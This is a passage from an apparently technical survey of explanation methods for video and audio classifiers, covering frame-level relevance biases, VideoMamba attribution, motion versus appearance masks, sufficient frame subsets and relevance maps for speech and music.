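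A low figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean the map is bad. For a clip of cricket bowling, several of the methods scored the wicket as the most relevant region, and the wicket is outside the box around the bowler.

### More relevance at the edges of a clip

Averaged over many clips, relevance is often concentrated on particular frames, such as the first or the last. The network may use those frames more, or the method that makes the maps may give them more relevance. Li and colleagues noticed that EP-3D's masks favoured the first and last frames on R(2+1)D but only the early frames on VGG16LSTM, so the network can affect which frames score highly.

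Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, examined such a preference in C3D, a 3D convolutional network for recognising sports. They made maps for 1,000 test videos with deep Taylor decomposition, which mainly means the z+ rule here. For each frame t, they added up the relevance of its pixels and divided by the clip's total, which gives the frame's share P_t. With 16 frames, equal shares would be 6.25%. They then fitted a curve to the average shares:

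P_t ≈ B·t² + C·t + D

B was 0.0010, and a positive B means the frames at both ends have more relevance than those in the middle. In the fitted curve, the end frames each have roughly 9% of the relevance and the middle frames about 4%.

Anders and colleagues also found a positive B, 0.0018, in maps of the squared gradient, so this border effect doesn't depend on one particular method. In an untrained copy of the network, B was negative, at −0.0005, because the middle frames have more connections to the output. The preference for border frames therefore comes from training.

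They also found slightly more relevance at the end of a clip than at the beginning, but this pattern depended on the method and reversed in the squared-gradient maps. In the z+ maps, the increase toward the end was strongest for clips taken from the first few dozen frames of a video, which often contain a title screen.

They attribute the border effect to 16 successive frames covering too little time, which makes the frames at the edges the closest the network gets to what happens before and after. If so, spreading the 16 frames over a longer stretch of video should weaken the effect. They tried ten step sizes, from one frame repeated 16 times to every 32nd frame. The effect was strong for small steps and weakened as the steps grew.

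Taking every second frame also raised accuracy by about 1% over the original 60%, without retraining the network. A prediction counts as correct here if the true class is among the network's top five. The gain is small, and Anders and colleagues picked the best of ten settings, so part of it may be luck. It also doesn't prove their explanation, since a clip that covers twice as much time may contain more of the action. The maps were still useful because they suggested a setting to change.

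### The first frame in VideoMamba

VideoMamba shows a stronger preference, possibly because of how it processes a clip. It is a state-space model, which reads tokens one after another and updates a fixed-size state at each step. A 16-frame clip becomes 3,136 patch tokens, preceded by a class token from which the classifier calculates its scores. Each block scans the sequence in both directions. In the forward scan, the class token comes before all the frames, so it receives no information from them. In the backward scan, it comes last, right after the first frame's tokens.

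Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the first frame had the highest score of all the frames, using 300 clips from each of three datasets. Kinetics-400 contains everyday human actions and COIN contains instructional videos. These are the results for the middle-sized VideoMamba:

| Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
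| Layer-CAM | 89.3% | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| MambaLRP | 35.7% | 67.0% | 12.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 10.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| READ | 6.7% | 28.0% | 3.7% |

Every row uses the same network and clips, so the large differences must come from the methods. MambaLRP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes relevance backward with rules adapted to this kind of network. READ, the new method of Trędowicz and colleagues, brings the figure down to chance on two datasets but not on Kinetics-400, where integrated gradients has a lower figure.

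### How READ divides the state

READ uses the fact that the state is a sum with one term for each token. In simplified form, the state after step s is

h_s = a_s · h_(s−1) + b_s · u_s

Here u_s is the new token's input, b_s sets how much of it enters the state, and a_s sets how much of the old state remains. The network calculates a_s and b_s from the clip, but once the clip is fixed they are just numbers. Writing the steps out up to the class token gives

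h_end = Σ_s (a_(s+1) · … · a_end) · b_s · u_s

so a token's contribution is what it put into the state, reduced by every later step.

In a three-frame example, each frame has one token with an input of 4, and b = 1 and a = 0.5 throughout. The backward scan reads frame 3, frame 2, frame 1 and then the class token, which adds nothing here. The state goes from 4 to 6 to 7 and ends at 3.5. Frame 3's input is halved three times and contributes 0.5 to the final state, while frame 2 contributes 1 and frame 1 contributes 2. The first frame therefore contributes four times as much as the third, although their inputs were equal.

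These contributions are exact, but they are contributions to the state of one block, and several further steps turn them into a map for a class:

1. The software measures how far each contribution moves the class token in a direction that raises the class score. A final normalisation removes the token's length, so a contribution that only makes it longer gets no credit. Each block can move the token a long way, so READ averages the gradient along that movement, much as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an image.
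2. A small convolution before each scan mixes every token with the few before it. READ passes part of each score back to those neighbours, within the same frame.
3. READ keeps only the 96 most important channels in each block and reduces scores that result from cancellation. If a patch has contributions of +5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the absolute values add up to 9, so READ multiplies its score by (1/9)².
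4. For a frame's score, READ averages its patches and divides by the square root of the amount that could have reached the class token from that frame, whatever it showed.

READ adds the results from all the blocks into one map, using a single forward pass and no backward pass. The total only estimates the class score, because READ ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. Step 4 directly reduces the first frame's advantage, so the method's design partly accounts for READ's lower figures in the table.

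### Is the preference for the first frame an error?

The order of the scan is part of the network, so the first frame may have more influence on the output. Trędowicz and colleagues ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise, in which no frame contains evidence of anything. With the Something-Something v2 model, MambaLRP's scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last (a correlation of −0.72 with frame number), while READ's showed no clear trend (+0.07). With the Kinetics-400 model, the correlations were −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ. MambaLRP therefore gives earlier frames higher scores even when the video has no content. Those scores could still be accurate, because the network scans noise in the same order as real video and reduces the later frames just as much.

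Hiding frames is a more direct test. The next table gives the difference between restoring the top-ranked parts first and removing them first, so higher is better. The temporal test ranks whole frames, the spatial test ranks patches within each frame, and the joint test ranks all patches of all frames together.| Test | Dataset | READ | MambaLRP | Integrated gradients | Layer-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
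| Temporal | Something-Something v2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.095 | −0.025 |
| Temporal | Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.074 | 0.049 | −0.024 |
| Temporal | COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.138 | 0.063 | −0.018 |
| Spatial | Something-Something v2 | 0.364 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.281 | −0.031 |
| Spatial | Kinetics-400 | 0.433 | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.241 | −0.029 |
| Spatial | COIN | 0.467 | 0.564 | 0.250 | 0.209 | −0.032 |
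| Joint | Something-Something v2 | 0.390 | 0.474 | 0.217 | 0.302 | −0.031 |
| Joint | Kinetics-400 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.245 | 0.258 | −0.029 |
| Joint | COIN | 0.547 | 0.610 | 0.265 | 0.243 | −0.032 |

MambaLRP leads on every spatial and joint measure. READ leads on the temporal measure for Kinetics-400 and COIN, and it also does so with the largest VideoMamba but not with the smallest. Across 54 combinations of dataset, network size and type of test, the two methods' average ranks are too close to tell apart.

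On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest more than twice as often as READ did, yet its temporal score was almost as good. The gap should be larger if most of those rankings were wrong. READ's narrow lead there also depends on steps 2 to 4. Without them, its score was 0.128, below MambaLRP's, while on Something-Something v2 the same steps lowered its score from 0.174 to 0.154. Layer-CAM had the strongest preference for the first frame and the lowest temporal score on Kinetics-400 and COIN, so its first-frame peaks are much harder to justify. Integrated gradients rarely favoured the first frame but also ranked frames poorly, so a map without this preference isn't necessarily faithful.

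READ has a clearer advantage in finding when something happens. COIN's annotations mark the start and end of each step in a procedure, such as opening a bottle. READ's highest-scoring frame fell within the marked step in 53% to 59% of 300 clips, depending on the size of the network. The figure was 47% to 50% for MambaLRP and 44% to 52% for random scores.

Frame rankings can also improve a classifier's results, as they did for Anders and colleagues. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked frames of each clip and replaced the rest with the clip's average colour. The network classified these clips more accurately than clips with the same number of evenly spaced frames. On COIN, when a moderate number of frames were kept, ranking them with either READ or MambaLRP could give higher accuracy than using the complete clips.

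Each VideoMamba block multiplies the output of its scan by a set of factors called a gate. In a further experiment, Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the network with gate values recorded from another clip. The network predicted the other clip's class in 88% of 40 pairs on Something-Something v2 and in 92% on Kinetics-400. When they transplanted the numbers that control the scan instead, this happened in 2% and 0% of pairs. They take this as support for keeping the gate in the calculation, which READ does by multiplying each contribution by the gate's value. But READ treats that value as fixed and doesn't trace which frames produced it. It can therefore give a low score to a frame that affected the prediction mainly through the gate, a limit that the faithfulness scores don't show.

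## Can a map separate what a video shows from how it moves?

A kitchen robot might classify a clip from its hand-mounted camera as "put down plate". Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, point out that the classifier could recognise the plate and guess the action, or recognise the downward movement and guess the object. The first classifier may fail when the hand covers the plate, and the second when someone lowers a different object. A relevance map can mark the plate in both cases, because the plate is also the thing that moves. *TraCE* (2026) describes a similar problem with video heat maps, which can mix a person's movement, an object's movement and the static background.

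Two tiny classifiers show why better scoring doesn't solve this. The first, max(x1, x2), detects a bright spot in either of two frames. The second, ReLU(x2 − x1), is the brightening detector from the previous section. For the clip (0, 2), both output 2, and gradient times input gives both the map (0, 2), as do integrated gradients and occlusion with a baseline of 0. Freezing the clip on its second frame separates them, because for (2, 2) the first classifier still outputs 2 and the second outputs 0.

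### Subtracting the still picture

An early method, discriminative relevance, used frozen clips of this kind. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, repeated each frame of a 16-frame clip to make a still clip of the same length, then made a map of the still clip for the same class. They subtracted this map from the frame's original map and treated the remainder as relevance due to motion.

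In a clip of pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene, especially edges. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained on the man's head and torso, mainly at the highest and lowest points of the exercise. The metal frame and a video watermark became negative, but that doesn't make them evidence against pull-ups. A pixel that scores 3 in the moving clip and 5 in the still one ends up at −2 because the two maps divide different class scores.

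Of the four still clips shown, the network also classified one as wall push-ups, one as golf swing and two as clean and jerk. It may have needed the movement to recognise pull-ups, or it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Hiley and colleagues called their method an approximation, and a year later several of them criticised it for relying on still clips unlike the training data.

Their replacement, selective relevance, needs no still clips. In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) applied an edge filter along the time axis of the relevance map. They kept relevance only where it changed by more than four standard deviations from frame to frame. They filtered the map instead of the video so that movement the classifier ignores, such as leaves in the wind, would be left out.

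On 1,010 videos, the filter raised the share of marked pixels that lay on moving parts of the picture from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor decomposition and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM. It kept only 10.5% of the relevance for deep Taylor decomposition and 2.6% for Grad-CAM, and Hiley and colleagues concluded that the network relied heavily on static context.

That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The filter detects changes in the map, which needn't match the classifier's use of motion. A wheel that spins in place may have constant relevance, so the filter would discard it even if the classifier relied on the spinning. Grad-CAM's map had only two time steps for 16 frames, so it could hardly change. Overlap with moving pixels doesn't show whether the classifier uses motion either, since a plate on its way to the table moves whether the classifier uses its path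 or its shape.

### Maps of optical flow

Another approach gives the classifier motion as its input. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014) describes a network whose input is a stack of optical flow fields instead of ordinary frames. A relevance map over this input can't highlight colour or texture, but it can still highlight some shape, because the outline of a moving hand, for example, is visible in the flow.

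*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) made maps for two detectors of faked face videos, one given ordinary frames and the other optical flow. The method adds as much noise inside the network as it can without spoiling the prediction, and marks the places that must stay clean as relevant. The maps most often marked the mouth for the frame detector, and the eyes and forehead for the flow detector. In 27 fakes, the region that human annotators named most often was in the frame detector's map 63% of the time and in the flow detector's 41%.

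Solopova and colleagues also report that the flow maps were twice as consistent over time, at about 0.87 compared with 0.42. But their formula measures the average share of the picture that the map marks, so the higher score means the flow maps mark larger regions, not steadier ones.

Each map explains a different network, so the two maps can't show how much a single network that sees ordinary video relies on the plate versus the movement.

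### Freezing some of the frames

One way to test an ordinary video classifier's use of motion is to change the motion in its input. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, first reversed whole clips. The F1 score of I3D, a 3D convolutional network, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something v2, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on KTH, a dataset of six actions such as boxing and waving. They then trained a mask with one value per frame to find the shortest stretch of frames that most reduced the class score when frozen or reversed.

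Vasu and colleagues combine a mask for frames with a mask for pixels. Their main version needs a classifier with two outputs, a noun for the object and a verb for the action. It works on eight frames:

1. The appearance mask M_a has a value for every pixel of every frame. The software blurs the pixels with low values: x_app = M_a · x + (1 − M_a) · blur(x).
2. The motion mask M_m has one value per frame. The software keeps frames with values above 0.5 and replaces every other frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, taken from the partly blurred clip.
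3. The classifier runs on the result, and a backward pass adjusts both masks together to keep the original noun and verb probable. Choosing a frame is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of the choice.
4. The software repeats this 500 times, which takes about 12 seconds per clip.

In a clip that the classifier labelled "pour water", the motion mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0. Copies of these two replaced the other frames, so the classifier saw frame 3 five times and then frame 6 three times. Copying real frames avoids the blended images that averaging produces and the false movements that shuffling produces.

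The quantity to minimise is

−log p(noun) − log p(verb) + area penalties + smoothness penalty + λ · mean of M_a · (1 − M_m)

The last term, the separation penalty, discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in replaced frames. Those marks would be wasted, because the classifier never sees the original content of a replaced frame. The penalty doesn't ensure that one mask finds evidence about objects and the other finds evidence about movement.

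### How well the two masks did

The tests used EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, which contain kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and Something-Something v2. The deletion score (lower is better) and the insertion score (higher is better) come from removal and restoration tests like those in the previous section, with blurring used to remove appearance and freezing used to remove motion. On the kitchen datasets, the appearance scores follow the noun and the motion scores follow the verb.

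These are the results for TSM, a convolutional video network. STEP and extremal perturbation have an added motion mask here, and "one mask" is the new method without the split.

| Dataset | Method | Deletion, appearance | Deletion, motion | Insertion, appearance | Insertion, motion | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 10% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Extremal perturbation | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 50% |
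| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 70% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | One mask | 0.22 | – | 0.59 | – | 21% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 12% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Extremal perturbation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 51% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 61% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | One mask | 0.43 | – | 0.81 | – | 20% |
| Something-Something v2 | Two masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 23% |
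| Something-Something v2 | Extremal perturbation | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 52% |
| Something-Something v2 | STEP | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 79% |
| Something-Something v2 | One mask | 0.18 | – | 0.39 | – | 51% |

Across TSM and a second network, the transformer TimeSformer, the two masks had the lowest deletion score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was appearance on Something-Something v2 with TSM. Other methods had the best insertion scores, except for motion on the two kitchen datasets with TimeSformer.

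Vasu and colleagues describe their masks as about five times sparser than the strongest competitor's. That holds against STEP, which also penalizes masks for being smaller than the allowed area. The one-mask version better shows how much the split itself reduces the number of pixels kept, because it has the same area penalty as the new method. It kept only 1.6 to 2.2 times as many pixels as the new method.

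They attribute their insertion scores to the small masks. To check this, they enlarged artificial masks of fixed precision from 5% to 60% of the clip, which raised insertion scores by 16% to 61% and changed deletion scores by only 9% to 12%. But deletion scores can look excellent even when a mask has collapsed. With a very small separation penalty on Something-Something v2, the motion mask collapsed and the motion deletion score fell to 0.03, while insertion fell to 0.04. The motion test starts from a clip that the appearance mask has already blurred, so confidence can be low before any frames are removed.

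This makes the motion result on Something-Something v2 hard to trust. With TSM, the frames that the motion mask kept preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips. On the kitchen datasets the figure was 98% or more, so an empty mask can't explain the low deletion scores there. On EGTEA Gaze+, using only the frames that the mask discarded changed the prediction in 82% of clips, compared with 11% to 12% for the other methods' motion masks.

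### Leaks between the masks

The noun output should shape the appearance mask, and the verb output should shape the motion mask. Vasu and colleagues tested this on 200 EGTEA Gaze+ clips by dividing the gradient from the unintended output by the gradient from the intended one for each mask. A ratio of 0 would mean that the unintended output had no influence. The median was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the noun output influenced the motion mask more than the verb output did.

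Leaks of this size are unsurprising, since replacing a frame removes both the movement and anything visible only in that frame. In one of the frames discarded from the "pour water" clip, the camera had turned away from the pot. The motion mask may have dropped that frame because of its poor view, which has little to do with motion. It seems safer to read the masks as showing which pixels must stay sharp and which frames must stay than as showing appearance and motion.

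Classifiers with a single output have no separate noun and verb outputs to guide the masks. For Something-Something v2, whose classes include "pushing something from left to right", the researchers added a term that rewards the motion mask for resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between mask and flow was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. If a motion mask favours frames with a lot of movement, that is therefore partly a result of the added term.

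The masks can still help in choosing what to test next. For the verb "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight while the classifier stayed about 90% confident, which suggests that it recognised the sink or running water. This result comes from only five clips, and Vasu and colleagues propose checking it by replacing every frame in a clip with the same one.

### A test with a known answer

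None of these results shows directly that a method divides the credit correctly, because nobody knows the right division. Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, built tasks where the answer is known. The classifiers take point clouds, sets of points in space from a depth sensor. The method runs four versions of a clip for each body region: the original, one with the region frozen, one with the region shrunk to a point that follows the same path, and one with that point held still. Writing f for the class score,

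motion = ½ · [(f_original − f_frozen) + (f_path − f_neither)]

shape = ½ · [(f_original − f_path) + (f_frozen − f_neither)]

If the four scores are 10, 4, 5 and 3, motion gets 4 and shape gets 3, which add up to 7, the drop from 10 to 3. These are Shapley values for two players. The method also reports the joint effect, which here is 10 − 4 − 5 + 3 = 4.

In one task, the two classes differed only in how an arm moved, and in the other only in the arm's shape. As expected, motion's share of the arm's importance was higher in the first task for all three networks (0.83 against 0.60, 0.86 against 0.30, and 0.92 against 0.61). But for two of the networks, motion's share was still more than half in the second task, where only shape could tell the classes apart. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for measuring how much motion matters in any one task. The method also depends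 on editing one region without disturbing the rest, which is harder in ordinary video, where freezing a moving plate would leave a hole in the background.

### The fewest frames that preserve the answer

Another kind of explanation looks for a small set of frames that is enough on its own, instead of scoring frames. *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) applies the idea of a minimal sufficient set of image patches to frames. In the main experiments, a set must again keep at least 90% of the original probability. The search removes one frame at a time, choosing the one whose removal leaves the probability highest. It then adds frames back in reverse order until the set is sufficient. For 16 frames, this takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs. The software fills each gap with the last kept frame before it, or with the first kept frame if none comes earlier. After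 finding a sufficient subset, it searches the remaining frames for another.

If a classifier gives the same answer when its subset is a single frame, that is direct evidence that it didn't need motion, because one frame is a still picture. The average subset had 1.1 of 16 frames for MC3-18, a convolutional network, on UCF101, and 2.8 of 8 for TimeSformer on Something-Something v2. The study reports identical subset sizes at all six thresholds for two other networks, even though they were tested on different datasets. This looks like a copying error, so their figures are best ignored.

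MC3-18 recognised only 20% of clips of people walking on their hands and often labelled them handstand push-ups. Its subsets for handstand push-ups help explain the mistake. They were mostly single frames of someone upside down with their arms bent or straight, and a frame of handstand walking can look just like that.

Subsets also show how a classifier uses frames in combination. A heat map may give frames 4 and 11 equal scores whether the classifier needs both or either one would be enough. The search finds one subset of two frames in the first case and two subsets of one frame each in the second.

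It can also look for frames that support a class the model rejected. V-JEPA 2, a video transformer, labelled a clip "stuffing something into something", but the person only pretended to do this and then took the object back out. The frame subsets that supported the wrong label came mainly from the early part of the clip. A subset for the correct label included the frame where the object comes out, and keeping only that subset raised the correct label's probability from 0.09 to 0.91.

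A subset of frames doesn't show where in the frame the evidence is, and a two-frame subset doesn't settle whether the model used motion. For "bending something until it breaks", V-JEPA 2 needed one frame with an intact match and one with a broken match. It may have responded to the bending that the two frames imply, or only to the match being intact in one frame and broken in the next.

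## How is relevance assigned to sound?

It is less obvious which parts to score in a sound than in a picture, where a reader can see what a marked region contains. Software can score every sample (one reading in the waveform) or every cell of a spectrogram (one frequency band in one short window). It can also score larger units, such as a stretch of time, a frequency band, a spoken word, or one source in a mixture, such as the drums in a song. Small units give detailed maps that are hard to interpret. One second of speech may contain 8,000 samples but only a few words, and nobody can hear what a single sample contributes.

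### Spoken digits as waveforms and spectrograms

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, made relevance maps of both the samples and the spectrogram cells of the same recordings. They recorded 60 people in quiet offices saying each digit from 0 to 9 in English 50 times. The 30,000 recordings total about 9.5 hours and make up the AudioMNIST dataset, named after the MNIST set of handwritten digits.

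They trained networks to recognise the digit and the speaker's sex. Only 12 of the speakers were women, so the second task used those 12 and 12 randomly chosen men. The speakers in the test sets were never in the training sets. They placed each recording at a random position in one second of silence, which gave an input of 8,000 samples. One network, AudioNet, took this waveform directly. The other, a version of the image classifier AlexNet, took a spectrogram of 227 × 227 cells.

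| Network | Input | Scores in a map | Accuracy, digit | Accuracy, speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | spectrogram | 51,529 | 95.82% | 95.87% |
| AudioNet | waveform | 8,000 | 92.53% | 91.74% |

Becker and colleagues used LRP to make the maps. The same spectrogram of a woman saying "zero" had different maps for the digit and for the speaker's sex. The digit maps for "zero" and "one" also differed, but the researchers found it hard to connect the marked areas with particular speech sounds. The maps for the speaker's sex were easier to interpret because most of the relevance was at low frequencies. This suggested that the network used the fundamental frequency, which people hear as the pitch of the voice, and the lowest harmonics, which are whole multiples of it.

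In the waveform maps, the loud samples had most of the relevance and the silence around the word had none. Becker and colleagues call the silence's lack of relevance intuitively plausible, but the LRP rule they give always scores a sample of 0 as 0, just as gradient times input does with the cat's black fur. The short silence before the "t" in "eight" could help a network recognise the word, even though an LRP map would show almost nothing there.

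### Testing the maps on changed recordings

Becker and colleagues tested the waveform maps by setting some of the samples to 0 and running the digit network again. Zeroing 1% of the signal (at most 80 samples) reduced accuracy from 92.53% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest samples, and to 77% when they chose those with the highest LRP scores.

Removing the loudest samples is the more demanding comparison, because LRP scores depend partly on loudness. The further drop of 8 percentage points shows that the maps also reflect how the network uses the samples. Setting a loud sample to 0 can create a click, which may itself disturb the network. But clicks should be worst when the loudest samples are removed, so they don't easily explain why removing samples by LRP score caused the larger drop.

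Zeroing random samples barely affected the waveform network that classifies the speaker's sex until 60% of the signal was gone. Becker and colleagues suggest that the waveform networks may rely on the signal's envelope, its overall rise and fall in loudness. Random gaps leave the envelope mostly intact, while removing the loudest samples damages it. They left investigating this explanation to future work.

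They tested the spectrogram maps by changing the pitch of the voices, stretching the frequency axis by a factor of 1.5 for men and compressing it to 0.66 of its size for women. Each voice's fundamental frequency and harmonics then roughly matched those of the opposite sex. Accuracy fell from 95.87% to 20.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across the test splits. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, but the network gave the opposite answer in about 80% of cases, which is strong evidence that it relied on frequency.

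The experiment doesn't isolate the fundamental frequency, though, because rescaling the whole frequency axis also moves the resonances of the mouth and throat, which differ between men and women too. The low-frequency maps support the pitch explanation, but changing the pitch without moving the resonances would test it more directly.

### Comparing waveform and spectrogram maps

A waveform map has no frequency axis, so a reader can't directly compare it with a spectrogram map. Frommholz and colleagues solved this with DFT-LRP, a method that carries relevance one step further back, from samples to frequencies. Every sample is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The software can therefore treat these waves as the inputs of an extra layer that adds them up, and divide each sample's relevance among them with LRP's basic rule:

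R_k = Σ_n (c_kn / x_n) · R_n

Here x_n is the value of sample n, R_n is its relevance, and the wave with frequency k contributes c_kn to x_n. If a low and a high wave contribute 3 and 1 to a sample with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. If they contribute 2 and −1 to the next sample, whose relevance is 1, they receive 2 and −1. The low wave's total is 3.5 and the high wave's is −0.5, which add up to the original relevance of 3. The extra layer doesn't change the sound, so the network's output stays the same.

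Frommholz and colleagues compared a waveform network with YAMNet, a network that takes mel spectrograms, on one-second clips of city noises. Average test accuracy was similar, at 54.94% for the waveform network and 53.52% for YAMNet. For each class, they found the frequency band with the most relevance in every clip and averaged the bands. These are some of the results:

| Class | Frequency, waveform network | Frequency, YAMNet | Accuracy, waveform network | Accuracy, YAMNet |
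|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children playing | 528 Hz | 482 Hz | 65.44% | 64.43% |
| Air conditioner | 201 Hz | 273 Hz | 89.17% | 40.17% |
| Car horn | 791 Hz | 201 Hz | 87.10% | 85.48% |
| Drilling | 1,414 Hz | 528 Hz | 52.40% | 55.35% |
| Engine idling | 71 Hz | 236 Hz | 56.55% | 70.18% |

The two networks recognised car horns almost equally well while relying most on very different frequencies. For air conditioners, they relied on similar frequencies, but one was more than twice as accurate. The frequency with the most relevance is therefore a poor indicator of how well a network recognises a class. The average can also mislead, because if half the clips peak in band 10 and half in band 30, the average is band 20, which may have had little relevance in any clip.

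The individual maps differ in ways that these averages hide. In a recording of a siren, the waveform network's relevance followed the pitch as it rose and fell, while YAMNet's stayed on the same frequencies. In a recording of a barking dog, YAMNet's map marked several barks, while the waveform network's concentrated on the first. YAMNet classified a recording of another dog as children playing. Its map looked much like the one for the correctly recognised dog and differed mainly in the fundamental frequency, so a reader who saw only the overall pattern would probably have missed the mistake.

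### Why hiding a sound is different from hiding an object

Covering a square of a photograph can hide a dog's face and little else, but covering a square of a spectrogram rarely hides just one sound, because sounds that occur together add up. A cell where a voice and a guitar overlap contains energy from both, so hiding it removes part of each. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, describe this as a lack of occlusion in audio and compare overlapping sounds to transparent objects.

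They also point out that a single sound often occupies separate places on a spectrogram. A sung note at 200 hertz has harmonics at 400, 600 and 800 hertz. A guitar note at 300 hertz has harmonics at 600 and 900, so hiding the band around 600 hertz weakens both notes but leaves most of each audible. The sung note's pitch can still be heard from its other harmonics, so the class score may hardly drop even if the classifier relies on that pitch. Hiding one piece of redundant evidence can make it look irrelevant, as with the two goldfish.

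Position also has a different meaning in a spectrogram. A bird is still a bird when it moves across a photograph, but a voice that moves up the frequency axis becomes a higher voice. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, this shift was enough to reverse the classifier's answer. The meaning of position also affects how software can fill a gap. Blurring a photograph softens its edges, but blurring a spectrogram along the frequency axis, or copying in a neighbouring band, adds energy at pitches that weren't in the recording.

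Even silence can be difficult to represent. Becker and colleagues converted their spectrograms to decibels and subtracted from each cell its average over the training set. A 0 then means the average level for that cell, so masking with zeros would insert average sound instead of silence. In a waveform, a 0 is silence, but a sudden gap can still sound unnatural.

### Time segments and frequency bands

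SLIME (Sound LIME) scores pieces of sound large enough to hear. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) describes three versions, which hide segments of time, individual frequencies, or rectangular blocks of the spectrogram. Each version then fits LIME's weighted sum to the classifier's outputs.

For the time version, they divided one-second excerpts of music into ten segments of 100 milliseconds, because shorter pieces are hard to hear clearly. They used 1,000 random combinations of hidden segments and reported the three segments that influenced the output most. Ten segments have only 1,024 combinations, so trying every one would have taken hardly more computation and removed the randomness.

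Mishra and colleagues tested SLIME on two classifiers that detect singing. A decision tree, which sorts excerpts with a series of yes-or-no rules, was 71.4% accurate, and a random forest, which combines many such trees, reached 76.3%. Singing was present in 57.5% of the test data, so both did better than always answering "singing". But when the researchers listened to the segments that mattered most to the decision tree, many contained the strong start of an instrumental note as well as a voice.

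They then chose two excerpts in which the singing and the instruments were in separate parts. In the first, the singing was in segments 0 to 3. The tree's top three segments were 6, 5 and 3, and the forest's were 0, 2 and 6. In the second, the singing was in segments 6 to 9. The tree's top three were 0, 4 and 6, and the forest's were 6, 9 and 8. In each excerpt, only one of the tree's top three segments contained singing, about what random choice would give. Yet the tree's predicted probability of singing was 0.80 for the first excerpt and 0.92 for the second.

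Mishra and colleagues conclude that the decision tree doesn't generalise. Their examples suggest that it responds to instruments, but the excerpts they compare all come from one song, so they would have to test more music to establish how common the fault is.

A time segment also can't show which of several simultaneous sounds mattered. Blocks of the spectrogram can narrow this down, and for a convolutional singing detector they often agreed with a gradient map. But each block can contain parts of several instruments.

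Like the maps for photographs, these maps depend on what replaces the hidden part of the input. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) studied ways to hide parts of a sound, again using a neural network that detects singing. They report that SLIME's explanations changed with the content they put in the hidden part.

### Separated instruments

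audioLIME avoids cutting across instruments by hiding whole ones. Haunschmid and colleagues use source separation, software that estimates the individual recordings that make up a mix. It may split a song into voice, drums, bass, piano and everything else. audioLIME then mixes different combinations of these sources, runs the classifier on each mix and fits a weighted sum. The result is a score for each instrument, and a listener can play the highest-scoring one.

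With four to six sources there are only 16 to 64 combinations, so the software can try them all. An earlier approach by Haunschmid and colleagues treated the spectrogram as a picture with about 300 superpixels and needed 50,000 random combinations for each explanation. Trying every combination also ensures that repeated runs give the same map, which random sampling doesn't guarantee.

To check whether audioLIME finds a known shortcut, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish guitar from piano in two-second clips. Every guitar clip in the training data also had drums, and no piano clip did. One version was 99.87% accurate on new clips that followed this pattern. When the drums accompanied the pianos instead, its accuracy fell to 12.58%, so it had evidently learned to detect drums. The accuracy of a second version, trained on clips that could also include strings, fell from 99.24% to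 4.58%.

On the clips with drums and piano that the classifiers labelled "guitar", audioLIME scored drums highest in more than 99% of cases. This held with the original recordings of each instrument and with three separation set-ups that estimated them. *audioLIME* (2020), a shorter paper on the same method, also reports sensible explanations for two music taggers, which label songs with descriptions.

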